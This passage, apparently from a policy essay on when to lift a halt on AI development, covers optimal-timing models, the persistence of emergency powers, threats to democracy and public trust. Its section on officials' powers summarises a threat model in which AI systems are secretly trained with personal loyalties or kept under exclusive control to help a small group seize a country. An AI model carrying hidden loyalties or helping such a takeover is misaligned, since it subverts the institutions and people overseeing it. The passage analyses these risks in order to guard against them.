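More than twenty years earlier, Bostrom had reached almost the opposite conclusion. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) starts from the enormous number of happy people who could live in the accessible universe if humanity colonised it. Every year of delay prevents some of those lives, so slow progress forgoes a huge amount of happiness. Bostrom nevertheless argues that someone who wants the greatest total happiness should put all their effort into making sure that colonisation happens at all, rather than making it happen sooner.

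If the future could last a billion years and every year is equally valuable, a one-year delay loses one billionth of the total value, while cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point gains one hundredth. The cut in risk is therefore worth a delay of ten million years. On this reasoning, declaring the period over thirty years late hardly matters, although a halt that became permanent would be nearly as bad as extinction.

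The two papers reach different conclusions because they count different people's interests. *Astronomical Waste* mostly takes an impersonal view, in which the happiness of people who might exist in a million years matters as much as anyone's. The 2026 paper takes a "person-affecting" view, which considers only the interests of people who already exist. Even a twenty-year delay would be too long for many of them. Bostrom wrote in the earlier paper that utilitarians who hold a person-affecting view should accept "a modified version" of his conclusion about safety. Judging by the 2026 models, the modification is very large.

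Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, objected there that almost nobody is indifferent to human extinction as long as everyone now alive has a good life. He added that if earlier generations had reasoned this way, they would have gambled everything on slim chances of immortality and probably wiped themselves out. Bostrom replied that the person-affecting view is not his final position and that he was examining one part of a complicated question at a time. He also argued that governments act more as if they care about current citizens than as if they care equally about everyone who might ever live. Habryka agreed that governments favour the living, but said that this is very different from not caring whether humanity survives. Another reader cited a survey by Schubert and colleagues in which people did not find extinction uniquely bad when asked about it directly.

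Even modest concern for future generations lengthens the best wait before launch in Bostrom's model. One reader reran the model assuming that people would give up 10 percent of their life expectancy for future generations. If risk starts at 20 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, they would wait 11 years instead of eight months. Their life expectancy would fall from 1,120 years to about 1,008, and the risk at launch would fall from 19 percent to about 6. Every wait in Bostrom's main table grew by at least four years. If people were willing to give up half their life expectancy, every wait would be at least 28 years. The case for launching within months therefore depends on existing people caring almost nothing about future generations, which seems unlikely, at least for parents.

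### Growth against the risk of extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones (2023) asks how much danger people should accept in return for becoming richer. In his model, each year of using AI raises consumption by 10 percent but also brings a small chance of extinction. He values a year of life for an average American at about $250,000, or about six times the $40,000 that person consumes in a year. If the chance of extinction is 1 percent a year, the expected loss from another year of AI is equivalent to 6 percent of consumption, which is less than the 10 percent gain, so people should continue. If the chance is 2 percent, the loss is 12 percent and they should stop immediately. The break-even chance is about 1.7 percent a year.

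In Jones's model, people should accept less danger as they get richer, because their lives become more valuable to them. How quickly depends on how much they enjoy extra money. If every doubling of income adds the same amount to their wellbeing and the yearly risk is 1 percent, they should use AI for 40 years, which would make them 55 times richer but carry a one-in-three chance of extinction. Under another standard assumption, that wellbeing has a ceiling no amount of money can raise, they should stop after four and a half years, with 57 percent more consumption and a total risk of 4 percent. Jones says that he made up the risks of 1 and 2 percent to illustrate the tradeoff.

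If existing AI could produce 5 percent growth during a halt, lifting the halt would add only another 5 percentage points, and the break-even danger would fall by half, to about 0.8 percent a year. An authority that expects high growth from today's models should therefore want better evidence of safety before it lifts a halt for economic reasons.

Jones finds that people can rationally accept much larger risks if AI also reduces mortality, because years of life don't lose their value in the way that extra money does. His work and Bostrom's agree that people would lose fairly little from a late declaration if superintelligence only made them richer, but a great deal if it also stopped them from dying.

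Jones (2025) notes in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* that American government agencies value a life at about $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's economic output per person. In most of his scenarios, society should spend at least 1 percent of its output every year on reducing the risk, even if it places no value on future generations. If the danger then ends, the same emergency measure could go from being well worth its cost to being worth nothing within a year.

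Jones's first model doesn't allow a pause to make AI safer. *'The AI Dilemma'* (Houlden, 2024) extended it to include pauses. Houlden later found an error in the code that calculated the optimal pauses. In the corrected version, released in August 2025, pausing is optimal in some cases.

### Whether superintelligence would deliver

All these gains depend on superintelligence being able to extend life and on people getting access to the treatments. Bostrom told a reader that he had picked the 1,400-year figure somewhat arbitrarily, to show that life expectancy can rise despite a high risk. Another reader asked what would happen if only the world's roughly 3,000 billionaires received the treatment. Average life expectancy would then rise by less than five hours. That case is extreme, but the benefits of an earlier declaration depend on how quickly ordinary patients would get the new medicine.

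The models also assume that the worst a failed launch can do is kill everyone. *Nick Bostrom Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* calls this one of its biggest weaknesses, since an AI or the people who control it might instead create a future worse than extinction. Counting such outcomes would lower the break-even risk, possibly by a lot.

People might also find a slower but safer way to live longer. One critic complained that Bostrom models a fall in death rates without superintelligence but never estimates how likely this is. Bostrom admits it could change the best date considerably. In reply to a similar point, he said progress in longevity medicine has been slow so far, but AI short of superintelligence might speed it up. He regards that as another reason to pause late instead of early. If people became safe from both ageing and civilisational collapse, he would favour much slower and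 more cautious development.

### Whether safety research would continue

Waiting helps only if people learn something in the meantime. Bostrom expects them to learn most once they have a system close to superintelligence to study, so he recommends "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In one of his scenarios, safety research cuts the risk at a rate of 70 percent a year for the first few months after such a system exists, then 25 percent for a year, and then 5 percent for the next five years. If the risk starts at 20 or 50 percent, the best pause lasts 1.3 years, ending when the rate falls to 5 percent. When he also lets the decision-maker choose when to build the system, the best choice is often to build it sooner than planned and then pause.

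If he is right, a halt that forbids building such a system makes people wait through the years when safety research is least productive, so they go without the system's benefits for little added safety. In a separate version of the model, tests reveal how dangerous the system is, and the resulting policy depends on the test results instead of a fixed date.

Gan finds that doing safety research now is sometimes better than waiting for stronger models. Research on stronger models may be more productive, and its findings are less likely to be out of date by the time people need them. In one of Gan's cases, half of what researchers know about safety stops being useful with each unit of progress in capability. But if researchers wait, people have less protection during the earlier stages. Nobody knows how much of today's safety research will apply to superintelligence, so an authority can't assume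 that each extra year of a halt makes AI safer by the same amount.

### Taking the risk on other people's behalf

Someone who launches superintelligence puts everyone at risk, including children and people who would never agree to it, whereas a heart patient chooses surgery only for himself. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström (2026) accuses Bostrom of saying nothing about consent. He thinks it would be too much to require everyone on Earth to agree, but wants a solid majority of the world's population to support such a step before anyone takes it. He also doubts that people have the preferences built into the models. He expects that most people would think it mad to be asked what chance of extinction they would accept in return for living to 1,000.

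The AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit made a related objection on LessWrong, arguing that the surgery comparison leaves out the patient's own wishes and lets a social planner decide when to operate. Bostrom answered that a patient can use an analysis of the risks without giving up the right to choose, and that his calculations don't settle who should decide about AI. Häggström is unconvinced by this kind of defence and calls the paper's focus on existing people a "deniability clause" that allows Bostrom to argue for speed without taking responsibility for the recommendation. Bostrom does state that his analysis supports no particular policy, but many readers will instead remember his abstract's claim that even high probabilities of catastrophe are "often worth accepting".

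A halt that lasts too long also raises a problem of consent. A dying patient who wants to take a chance on superintelligence hasn't agreed to wait, and neither have the billions of people who would live under restrictions they never voted for. In the LessWrong discussion, one reader compared a government that blocks medical progress to a man holding a gun to a surgeon's head. Another replied that patients have no right to discoveries nobody has made yet, so delaying those discoveries fails to help patients but doesn't harm them. While the danger lasts, the second reader has the better argument, because the government is protecting everyone else from a risk the patient has no right to impose on them. Once the danger is over, the government is keeping people from getting help without protecting anyone, and the comparison with the gunman becomes much harder to dismiss.

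## Emergency powers and central control that outlast the danger

Enforcing a halt on AI requires powers that officials may be slow to give up. If they keep those powers after the danger has passed, the public loses some control over its own government, as well as medical advances and economic growth. In the worst case, nobody can end the halt. No government has enforced such a halt, so the best evidence comes from ordinary states of emergency, which leaders usually present as temporary and sometimes keep for decades.

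### An emergency that began in 1979

In 1973 a US Senate committee found that four outdated national emergencies were still legally in force. Franklin Roosevelt had proclaimed the oldest during the bank failures of 1933, Harry Truman one during the Korean War, and Richard Nixon the other two. Congress responded with the National Emergencies Act of 1976, which ended all four and set rules for new ones (Little, History.com).

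Under the Act, an emergency ends automatically on its anniversary unless the president publishes a notice in the Federal Register and sends it to Congress within the 90 days before. A president can renew an emergency this way any number of times. Congress.wiki's *Record* (2026) reproduces a March 2026 message in which Donald Trump cites the rule on automatic expiry and renews an emergency under it for another year.

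Jimmy Carter proclaimed the first emergency under the Act on 14 November 1979, ten days after militants seized the American embassy in Tehran and took its staff hostage. The hostages came home in January 1981, but every president since then has renewed the emergency. Trump renewed it again on 3 November 2026, explaining in the White House's *Continuation of the National Emergency with Respect to Iran* (2026) that relations "have not yet normalized" and that the two countries are still implementing agreements from January 1981. The emergency has now outlasted the hostage crisis that prompted it by more than 45 years, although relations are still hostile and the United States fought a war with Iran in 2026.

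The Brennan Center for Justice's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* lists 91 emergencies that presidents had proclaimed by late June 2026. Judging by renewal dates, about 47 were still in force, and roughly half of those were more than ten years old. The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting* gives the number as 48. The Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, found that the number of ongoing emergencies over foreign threats has risen steadily since the mid-1980s.

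These numbers are less alarming than they sound. All but about five of the 47 rest on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), a 1977 law that lets presidents freeze property and block transactions in response to threats from abroad. Most are sanctions programmes against foreign governments, armed groups or traffickers, so Americans who have no dealings with the targets would barely notice them. American presidents also have less sweeping emergency powers than many other leaders. Goitein (2025) points out in *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule* that presidents get these powers mainly from Congress, while many constitutions let a head of state suspend some or all rights.

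Many emergencies also end. Of the first 30 on the Brennan Center's list, declared between 1979 and January 2001, only six were still in force in 2026. George H. W. Bush ended the South African emergency in 1991, as apartheid was collapsing, and Bill Clinton ended the Haitian one in 1994. But at least five of the others ended only because a newer emergency replaced them. For example, Barack Obama let an emergency over Russian uranium expire in 2013 after proclaiming another that protected the same property.

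### Why presidents keep renewing them

Renewing an emergency takes a president almost no effort. The Iran notice is less than two pages long. Casey, Rennack and Elsea (2024) note in *The International Emergency Economic Powers Act*, a report for Congress, that some experts regard the yearly renewals as a formality, and that emergencies under IEEPA often last nearly a decade. Even missing the deadline may not prevent renewal. A second Iran emergency, from 1995, technically lapsed for two months in 2018 because the notice came late, and Trump then renewed it.

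Ending an emergency against the president's wishes is much harder. Congress originally gave itself the power to do so by a vote of both houses, without the president's signature. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled that such votes were unconstitutional. Congress now has to pass a resolution that the president can veto, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds majority in each house. Diamond (2026), in *One Emergency After Another*, calls that majority "effectively insurmountable". In 2019 Congress voted to end Trump's emergency at the Mexican border, but he vetoed the resolution and Congress didn't have the votes to override him. Joe Biden ended that emergency on his first day in office, and Trump brought it back on the first day of his second term.

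Some emergencies last because officials come to rely on them for routine work. Six times between 1983 and 2001, presidents proclaimed an emergency to keep export controls running after the ordinary law authorizing them had lapsed. The last of the six was still in force in 2026. An emergency can also outlast its main purpose. In 2014 Obama removed the substantive provisions of a 2003 emergency that protected Iraqi assets but left the emergency itself in place, and Trump renewed it in May 2026.

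Presidents also find new uses for existing emergency powers. Biden proclaimed an emergency in 2021 to impose sanctions on foreign drug traffickers, and in 2023 he used the same emergency to allow the call-up of military reservists. He also tried to use the COVID-19 emergency to cancel more than $400 billion of student debt. Trump proclaimed an energy emergency on his first day back in office, on the grounds that the country produced too little energy. Federal agencies have since used it to keep coal plants open and scale back environmental reviews, while the administration has tried to block wind power. According to Diamond, Trump issued roughly as many emergency orders outside IEEPA in one year as any recent predecessor did in a whole presidency.

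Courts sometimes stop such uses of emergency powers, but they rarely end the emergency. The Supreme Court struck down Biden's debt relief, and in February 2026 it ruled that IEEPA didn't allow Trump to impose global tariffs. A month later, Trump renewed the emergency he had declared to justify many of those tariffs.

A leader gains little from ending an emergency that is no longer needed. A president who lifts emergency sanctions gives up a bargaining tool and may look weak, while the people who benefit are mostly foreigners who can't vote in American elections. An expiry date therefore offers little protection when the person who holds the power can also renew it.

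### Emergencies and democratic decline

*Autocratization by Decree* (Lührmann and Rooney, 2020) found, using data on 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016, that democracies were 75 percent more likely to erode during a state of emergency. An earlier draft, *When Democracy has a Fever* (2019), put the figure at 59 percent, which suggests that the size of the effect depends on how one analyses the data. Both figures are relative increases, so if 4 in 100 democracies would otherwise erode in a given year, a 75 percent increase would raise that to 7.

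The correlation doesn't show that emergencies cause the decline. A leader who already wants to weaken the courts has an extra reason to declare an emergency, and a war or an attempted coup can damage a democracy with or without a declared emergency. Lührmann and Rooney's draft compares emergencies to a fever, a symptom of illness that may also make the patient worse. *Terrorism and Democratic Recession*, an essay in the University of Chicago Law Review, considers three ways terrorism might harm democracy and tentatively puts less weight on emergency powers than on the growth of the state's machinery of repression and the rise of populist politics hostile to opposition.

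*Autocratization and States of Emergency* (Dagan and Benvenisty, 2026) compares South Korea, India, Hungary, Venezuela and Turkey, which had all been stable democracies for at least 15 years before they began to decline. The Israel Democracy Institute's *Summary* of the study describes how Hungary's government extended its powers through successive emergencies from 2015 onwards, first over migration, then COVID-19, then the war in Ukraine. Many of those powers were unrelated to the crisis at hand.

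Turkey's government declared a state of emergency after a failed coup in 2016. Over the next two years it purged judges, civil servants and academics, closed media outlets and arrested opponents. It also changed the constitution to concentrate power in the presidency, while its critics could hardly campaign. The emergency ended in 2018, but President Erdoğan has governed by decree under the amended constitution ever since. The emergency's most important effects had become permanent, which an outside observer would have missed by checking only whether it was over.

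Dagan and Benvenisty chose countries where democracy had declined, so their study can't show how often emergencies lead to such a decline. The institute acknowledges that many democracies have come through emergencies intact. On this evidence, emergency powers probably speed up a decline already under way more often than they start one.

A government that halts AI because of a real danger isn't necessarily led by an aspiring autocrat, so the 75 percent figure probably overstates the risk from the halt itself. But a long halt passes from one leader to the next. If one leader in 20 would abuse the halt's powers, the chance that at least one of ten leaders would is about 40 percent.

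Keeping emergencies legal is not enough to prevent this. *Unconstitutional States of Emergency* (Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali 2022) examined 853 emergencies and identified 115, about 13 percent, as unlawful. The rest were lawful but not necessarily harmless, since a constitution may permit a great deal. Autocratic governments were more likely than democratic ones to violate the constitution. Violations were also more likely where a second chamber of parliament had to approve the emergency, perhaps because some governments ignore the extra requirement.

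### Emergencies that ended on time

Governments do sometimes give up emergency powers promptly. After Hurricane Katrina in 2005, George W. Bush suspended the rule that contractors on federal building projects must pay the usual local wages. He revoked the order within two months. Canada's government used its Emergencies Act for the first time in February 2022, to clear protesters' trucks from the capital and border crossings, and gave up the powers after nine days. Obama's 2009 emergency over swine flu appears to have lapsed without anyone renewing or ending it, as Congress intended when it passed the National Emergencies Act.

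Other emergencies lasted longer, but people still ended them. Indira Gandhi ruled India under an emergency from 1975 to 1977 and had the constitution amended to limit judicial review of it. She then held an election and lost, and her successors reversed the amendment. In the United States, Congress ended the COVID-19 emergency in April 2023, after three years, with a resolution that Biden signed.

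In several of these cases, everyone could see that the immediate problem was over, because the flood had receded or the trucks had gone. The measures also hurt people who could complain effectively. Builders in Louisiana knew they were earning less because of Bush's order, and they had unions and members of Congress to speak for them.

The end of acute AI risk would be far less visible. But a halt, unlike a sanctions programme, would have powerful opponents from its first day, including some of the richest companies in the world. For the first few years, those opponents would be more likely to get it lifted too early than to let it drag on.

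### What officials would control during a halt

Barnett and Scher's Off Switch would give officials control over large clusters of advanced chips. The draft *International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would restrict research, which is a more intrusive power because someone has to decide which experiments scientists may run and which results they may publish. Officials who wanted to catch secret projects might also monitor individual researchers.

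The rules for existing AI systems could matter even more. Under a halt on new models, someone would still control the strongest current ones, and a government might exempt its army, its intelligence services or the agency that hunts for secret projects. It might also run its own laboratory to study how to make stronger systems safe. Each exemption could be reasonable alone, but together they could leave a few officials with AI that nobody else is allowed to match.

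South Korea's recent history shows why that would be dangerous. On 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk-Yeol proclaimed martial law and ordered soldiers to seize the National Assembly. He failed that night because large crowds turned out, parliamentary staff resisted and some security forces hesitated. A leader whose drones, police and government offices ran on obedient AI would depend much less on people who might refuse an order.

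In *AI-Enabled Coups* (Forethought, 2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe three ways AI could help a small group take over a country. The head of a government or company could replace staff with AI systems that are loyal to him personally. Someone could secretly train a loyalty into systems that other people then use throughout the government or the army. Or a few people could have exclusive access to AI that is exceptionally good at planning, hacking or designing weapons. The paper recommends sharing access to the most capable systems among several institutions so that each can check the others.

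A halt could make such a coup less or more likely, depending on whether it binds the government as well as the companies. If it binds both, nobody can pull far ahead. Without a halt, the first company to automate AI research might gain the exclusive lead that Davidson and his colleagues fear, and declaring the risk period over too early would bring that danger back. But if the halt exempts only the government, it removes the rivals who could have kept the government in check, and the danger grows with every year the exemption lasts.

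The economist Bryan Caplan considers an even worse outcome in *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008). He argues that the totalitarian regimes of the twentieth century didn't last mainly because dictators died and less committed successors replaced them, and because people could see that life was better in freer countries. New technology might solve the succession problem, he argues, for example by extending a dictator's life or by helping a regime select loyal followers. A world government would solve the other problem by leaving no freer country for comparison.

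Caplan guessed that there was a 5 percent chance that a totalitarian world government would arise within the next thousand years and then last for a thousand more. He put the chance at 0.1 percent if the number of independent countries didn't fall, and at 25 percent if it fell to one. He had no data behind these figures, but the gap between them shows how much he thought the risk depended on countries remaining separate.

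Most proposals for a halt would keep national governments separate. Under a treaty between the United States and China, each country would inspect the other, and neither would have much reason to let the other's officials use the agreement to accumulate power. A single global agency with its own advanced AI and its own means of force would be closer to what Caplan feared.

### How a pause could become a ban

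A government with no dictatorial ambitions could still keep a halt in place forever, because it may never get the evidence it has said it needs. If the halt forbids the experiments that would give people the "justified confidence" Barnett and Scher ask for, the condition for lifting it may be impossible to meet. Expertise would also fade as young scientists chose other fields, and after 30 years there might be few people left who could judge whether it was safe to restart.

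Officials also have an incentive to keep a halt in place too long. If an official lifts it and disaster follows, everyone will know whom to blame. If she keeps it for ten unnecessary years, patients will die of diseases that AI might have cured, but most of their families will never know that the halt may have been responsible. Other groups would also gain a stake in keeping the halt, such as inspectors whose careers depend on it, companies that sell monitoring equipment, and workers whose jobs stronger AI would put at risk.

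Lifting an international halt might require several governments to agree. If five governments had to consent, and each had an independent 80 percent chance of doing so in any given year, all five would agree in only about a third of years. In practice, a government's position tends to stay the same from year to year, so one determined opponent could block a declaration for decades. It might do so for reasons unrelated to safety, such as a fear of falling behind economically once development resumed.

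Legislators could also make a ban permanent from the start, as one of the American bills would. Lifting it would then require a new law, and supporters of AI would have to win a majority for something that most people had come to see as forbidden. This is one form of lock-in, in which an arrangement becomes too entrenched to realistically undo.

There are good reasons to doubt that a halt would last that long. Companies would lobby against it, and governments would be tempted to cheat. But a halt weak enough to collapse also protects people less while the danger lasts. If governments make it strong enough to hold for decades against rich opponents and foreign rivals, it will also be hard to end.

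### Narrower than emergency rule

Supporters of a halt can reply that limits on chips and training runs have little in common with the emergency powers that damaged Turkey or Hungary. Governments could impose them by ordinary law, without ruling by decree, closing newspapers or arresting opponents. The emergencies in Lührmann and Rooney's study let leaders bypass democratic constraints broadly, whereas an AI inspectorate would have authority over only a few hundred large data centres. Most people would never meet an AI inspector, just as most Americans never notice the Iran emergency. International inspectors have also monitored civilian nuclear plants for decades without threatening democracy in any country.

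This reply is strong as long as the powers stay narrow. A government that kept its chip limits for 20 years too long would delay many benefits, but voters could still replace it with one that promised to lift the limits. The risk to democracy comes mainly from powers added to the chip limits, such as control over research, surveillance of individuals and exemptions for the government's own AI. Legislators could refuse all of these and still limit chips.

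Even a narrow power can be useful to a politician. Trump's energy emergency gives him no authority over elections or newspapers, but his administration has used it to help the industries it favours. An official who decides which data centres may operate could reward friendly companies and threaten hostile ones. Some of those companies own social networks or run the AI systems people use to get news.

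Limits on chips may also have to cover smaller clusters over time. Suppose a law covers clusters of more than 10,000 chips, and each year better algorithms halve the computing power needed to build a dangerous system. After ten years, someone could build that system with about ten chips. Inspectors would then have to visit universities and small companies as well as large data centres, or officials would have to suppress the research that improves algorithms. A short halt could avoid this, but one that lasted decades might have to become more intrusive each year to keep working. The officials who ran it would then have far more power when the danger ended than when the halt began.

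## What each error does to public trust

Many people would conclude that the danger had never been real if a halt on AI went on for years without a disaster. If the authority instead declared the danger over and then had to reimpose its measures, people would have good reason to doubt its judgement. Either error could make people slower to act on the next warning, even a correct one.

People's belief that AI is dangerous, their trust in the authority in charge, and their willingness to live under its restrictions can each change without the others. In May 2020, for example, British newspapers revealed that Dominic Cummings, the prime minister's chief adviser, had driven his family about 260 miles during the national COVID-19 lockdown. Confidence in the government fell in England, but people had learned nothing new about the virus, and most went on following the rules. Over the first year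 of the pandemic, people in many countries gradually stopped keeping their distance from others but kept wearing masks, which was much less of a burden. Infection rates and the rules kept changing, so it is hard to know how much of the decline in distancing came from weariness with the restrictions.

### Evidence from tornado warnings

Tornado forecasters issue many warnings and soon find out whether each was right, so researchers can study how errors affect the public's response. *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) reports that about three quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms. About three in ten confirmed tornadoes strike without warning. A false alarm resembles an emergency that continues after the danger has gone. A tornado that strikes without warning resembles a catastrophe after a premature declaration, because people thought they were safe.

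Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared parts of the United States with different false-alarm ratios, the share of warnings that no tornado follows. They controlled for how often tornadoes struck, how strong they were and how much notice people had. An increase of one standard deviation in the ratio, a typical difference between areas, raised expected deaths by 12 to 29 percent and injuries by 14 to 32 percent. In 2011, tornadoes killed 252 people in Alabama in one day. Almost 80 percent of the warnings in Birmingham had been false, and a forecaster quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* has no doubt that false alarms caused deaths that year.

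Surveys of how people respond give a less alarming picture. Lim and colleagues questioned 4,162 residents of the southeastern states in 2016 and compared their answers with each county's record. In the average respondent's county, about 87 percent of the warnings over the previous five years had been false, yet a county's ratio of false alarms did not predict whether people took protective action. Respondents had little idea of the ratio and overestimated the warnings' accuracy. Oddly, those who believed false alarms were common were more likely to take action. An earlier survey of 804 people by Trainor et al. (2015) also found that people misjudged the ratio, but there the actual ratio did predict how they responded.

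The surveys depend on people's memories of how they reacted, and Simmons and Sutter's casualty figures can't show why anyone didn't take shelter. Together, the studies suggest that false alarms do some harm, but far less than in the fable of the boy who cried wolf.

*False Alarms and Missed Events* (Ripberger, Silva and colleagues, 2015) found that false alarms and missed tornadoes each lowered people's trust in the National Weather Service and made them less inclined to respond to future warnings. An authority therefore can't protect its reputation simply by erring on the side of caution. Forecasters also can't easily reduce both errors at once. Since 2012 they have issued fewer false alarms, but they have also detected a smaller share of tornadoes and given people less notice.

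Explaining a risk better can increase trust. The usual American tornado warning outlines an area on a map without giving the probability of a tornado. In two experiments, *The impact of probabilistic tornado warnings on risk perceptions and responses* compared this outline with five versions that gave probabilities. People understood the danger better and trusted the forecast more when they saw the probabilities, although colour-coding confused some of them. An authority that gave numerical estimates of the danger from AI, and of its own chance of being wrong, might similarly keep more trust after a mistake.

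False alarms about an AI emergency would probably have a stronger effect than false alarms about tornadoes. Sheltering from a tornado takes less than an hour, and people whose homes are spared often hear that another town was hit. A halt could burden people for decades, and they would have no such reminders that the danger was real.

### When prevention works

A measure that prevents a disaster also removes the most obvious evidence that it was necessary. People often call this the prevention paradox, although the epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose coined the term to describe how a measure can greatly benefit a population while offering little to each person in it.

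The year-2000 computer problem arose because many older programs stored years as two digits and might have read 2000 as 1900. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and very little went wrong on 1 January. Critics concluded that the warnings had been hype, noting that Italy and South Korea had done much less to prepare and also had few problems. Defenders of the spending replied that those countries depended less on old software and benefited from repairs that foreign suppliers had already made to products sold worldwide. They could also point to faults that slipped through, such as a computer in Sheffield that gave more than 150 pregnant women the wrong results for a Down's syndrome test. The date problem was clearly real, but people still dispute how much of the spending was necessary, and the small number of failures can't show which side is right.

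A quiet period proves little about whether AI is safe, especially if a halt was in place. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50 percent chance that AI is dangerous, and that if it is, the chance of a catastrophe over the next ten years is 60 percent without a halt and 5 percent with one. After ten quiet years without a halt, that person should lower their estimate to about 29 percent. After ten quiet years with a halt, they should lower it only to about 49 percent, because they would have expected quiet years either way. Many people would probably make the larger adjustment even after a halt, and so lose trust in a warning that was still almost as likely to be right as when it was issued.

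But supporters of a useless measure can make the same argument. If every quiet year counts as proof that the halt is working, nothing could show that it is unnecessary. Critics of the year-2000 repairs could compare countries that had prepared to different degrees, but a worldwide halt would leave no unrestricted country for comparison. The authority would need other evidence that the danger persists, such as tests of dangerous behaviour in contained systems or secret projects that its inspectors had caught. If it published that evidence regularly, people would have some reason to keep believing the warning, and they would notice if the evidence stopped coming.

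### Have early warnings about AI already cost trust?

Some people who worry about AI feared in 2023 that their warnings had become popular too soon. If dangerous systems were still decades away, the scientists and politicians who had spoken up would look foolish by about 2028, just when they needed people to listen. Others replied that AI would keep advancing so visibly that nobody would think the warnings silly. People who doubted this expected the public to enjoy AI's benefits and conclude that it was harmless.

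Opinion polls partly support both sides. In April 2023, 46 percent of 20,810 American adults told YouGov that they were very or somewhat concerned about AI causing the end of the human race. MarketingProfs reported that the share was only 36 percent in a smaller YouGov survey in late 2024, but it began rising again in 2025. Gallup (2026) found a similar dip and recovery on the broader question of whether AI does more harm than good, with 40 percent of Americans saying it does in 2023, 31 percent in 2025 and 39 percent in 2026. Concern faded while no disaster came but returned within a couple of years, so early warnings did not permanently stop people from listening. However, nobody had yet lived under a halt, and people may forgive a warning more easily if they haven't had to give anything up because of it.

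Political division may be a bigger problem than forgetting. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 42 percent of liberals and 45 percent of conservatives were concerned about that risk in 2023. By September 2026, the share had risen to 61 percent among liberals but was 44 percent among conservatives. Both groups had heard the same warnings and seen the same absence of disaster, so a "cry wolf" effect can't easily explain why their views diverged.

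Critics use the earlier warnings against the present ones. Ioan Marc Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, argues that technology companies have spent years predicting imminent disaster to advertise the power of their products, and that "none of that has come to pass". The political scientist John Mueller (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*, compares fears about AI with predictions of nuclear war, such as Hans Morgenthau's 1979 claim that the world was heading for a third world war and that nothing could be done about it. Mueller takes the peaceful end of the Cold War as evidence that such fears were exaggerated. That reading is disputed, since deterrence, arms control and the fear itself may all have helped to keep the peace.

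Mueller also complains that people who put the risk of extinction at 10 percent can claim to have been "90 percent right" if nothing happens. He is right that such a forecast is hard to disprove, but it would be just as hard to disprove if the risk really were 10 percent. He adds that Morgenthau's credibility suffered over time because he had been so certain, which is a good reason for an authority to state its doubts from the start.

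People can reject the idea that AI will cause human extinction without opposing restrictions on it. Jones wrote his essay for a campaign that wants people to pay more attention to the everyday harms of AI. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) also calls extinction scenarios absurd but says AI already does harm and carries many real risks. The public could stop believing in the original danger and still support some of the government's rules.

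### Support for restrictions, and for those who would run them

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found in September that 73 percent of Americans were concerned that future AI might threaten human survival, and 86 percent supported independent safety standards even if these slowed development. Only 30 percent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47 percent preferred a slowdown. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it. Opposition to superintelligence is stronger. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 58 percent of 1,000 registered voters surveyed opposed letting companies build it.

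Many people want rules from institutions they don't trust. *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (Navigator Research, 2026) reports that two thirds of Americans want more regulation of AI. Yet in a Pew Research Center survey reported by The Next Web (2026), 67 percent had little or no confidence that the government could regulate AI effectively. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 39 percent trusted neither party to handle AI well.

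This distrust seems to depend partly on who is in office. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) reports that the parties have switched positions on whether the government can regulate AI, and a Republican is now president. A halt lasting decades would span several such switches. At almost any time, a large part of the public would distrust whoever had the power to declare the halt over, even if that official had made no mistakes.

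The public might more readily trust a declaration from independent experts. When Navigator Research let people choose the three bodies they most trusted to regulate AI, 48 percent included independent experts, 33 percent a new federal agency and 21 percent an international organisation. The experts still fell short of a majority, and they could lose their lead after making an unpopular decision.

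These polls are also weak evidence of how long support would last. Most of them date from September and October 2026, soon after widely reported warnings about rogue AI agents. The share of people who put AI among their top five political issues had tripled since December, to 21 percent. In June, The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) found that 27 percent of voters thought human extinction from AI was likely, but only 6 percent named AI as one of their top two issues. Opinions held this loosely could change quickly once a halt began to hurt people. Half of Navigator Research's respondents named health and science among the things that made them most hopeful about AI, and a long halt would delay those benefits.

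Public compliance would matter less directly than it did in the pandemic. A lockdown fails if millions of people ignore it, but a limit on large data centres depends mainly on companies and governments complying. Ordinary people would affect the halt mostly through their votes, at least until it became strict enough to restrict universities and small businesses.

### Is lost trust a cost of its own?

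Lost trust does most of its harm by weakening the response to the next danger. After a premature declaration, the chance of catastrophe grows every month until the authority restores its measures, and a distrustful public may take many months to accept them again. If an estimate of the harm from a premature declaration already includes this delay, adding lost trust as a separate item would count the same harm twice.

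That calculation leaves out some harms. A person who decides that scientists exaggerated the danger from AI may listen to them less during the next pandemic. Officials who mislead the public also do wrong, even if no emergency follows. Nobody has a good estimate of how large these harms are.

Distrust can also be useful, since governments have sometimes used long emergencies to weaken democracy. People are right to believe an authority less if it often makes mistakes or hides them. Losing trust is harmful when the authority deserves more trust than it gets, which can easily happen after an honest declaration that met a reasonable standard of proof but turned out to be wrong.

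An authority that valued its reputation for its own sake would have a reason to hide its errors. After declaring the danger over, it might ignore the first signs that it was wrong, to avoid the embarrassment of reimposing the measures. If it had kept a halt going too long, it might extend the halt to avoid admitting that the last few years of it had been unnecessary. It could make both reversals easier by announcing in advance what evidence would lead it to restore the measures or to lift them.

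## How sure to be before declaring

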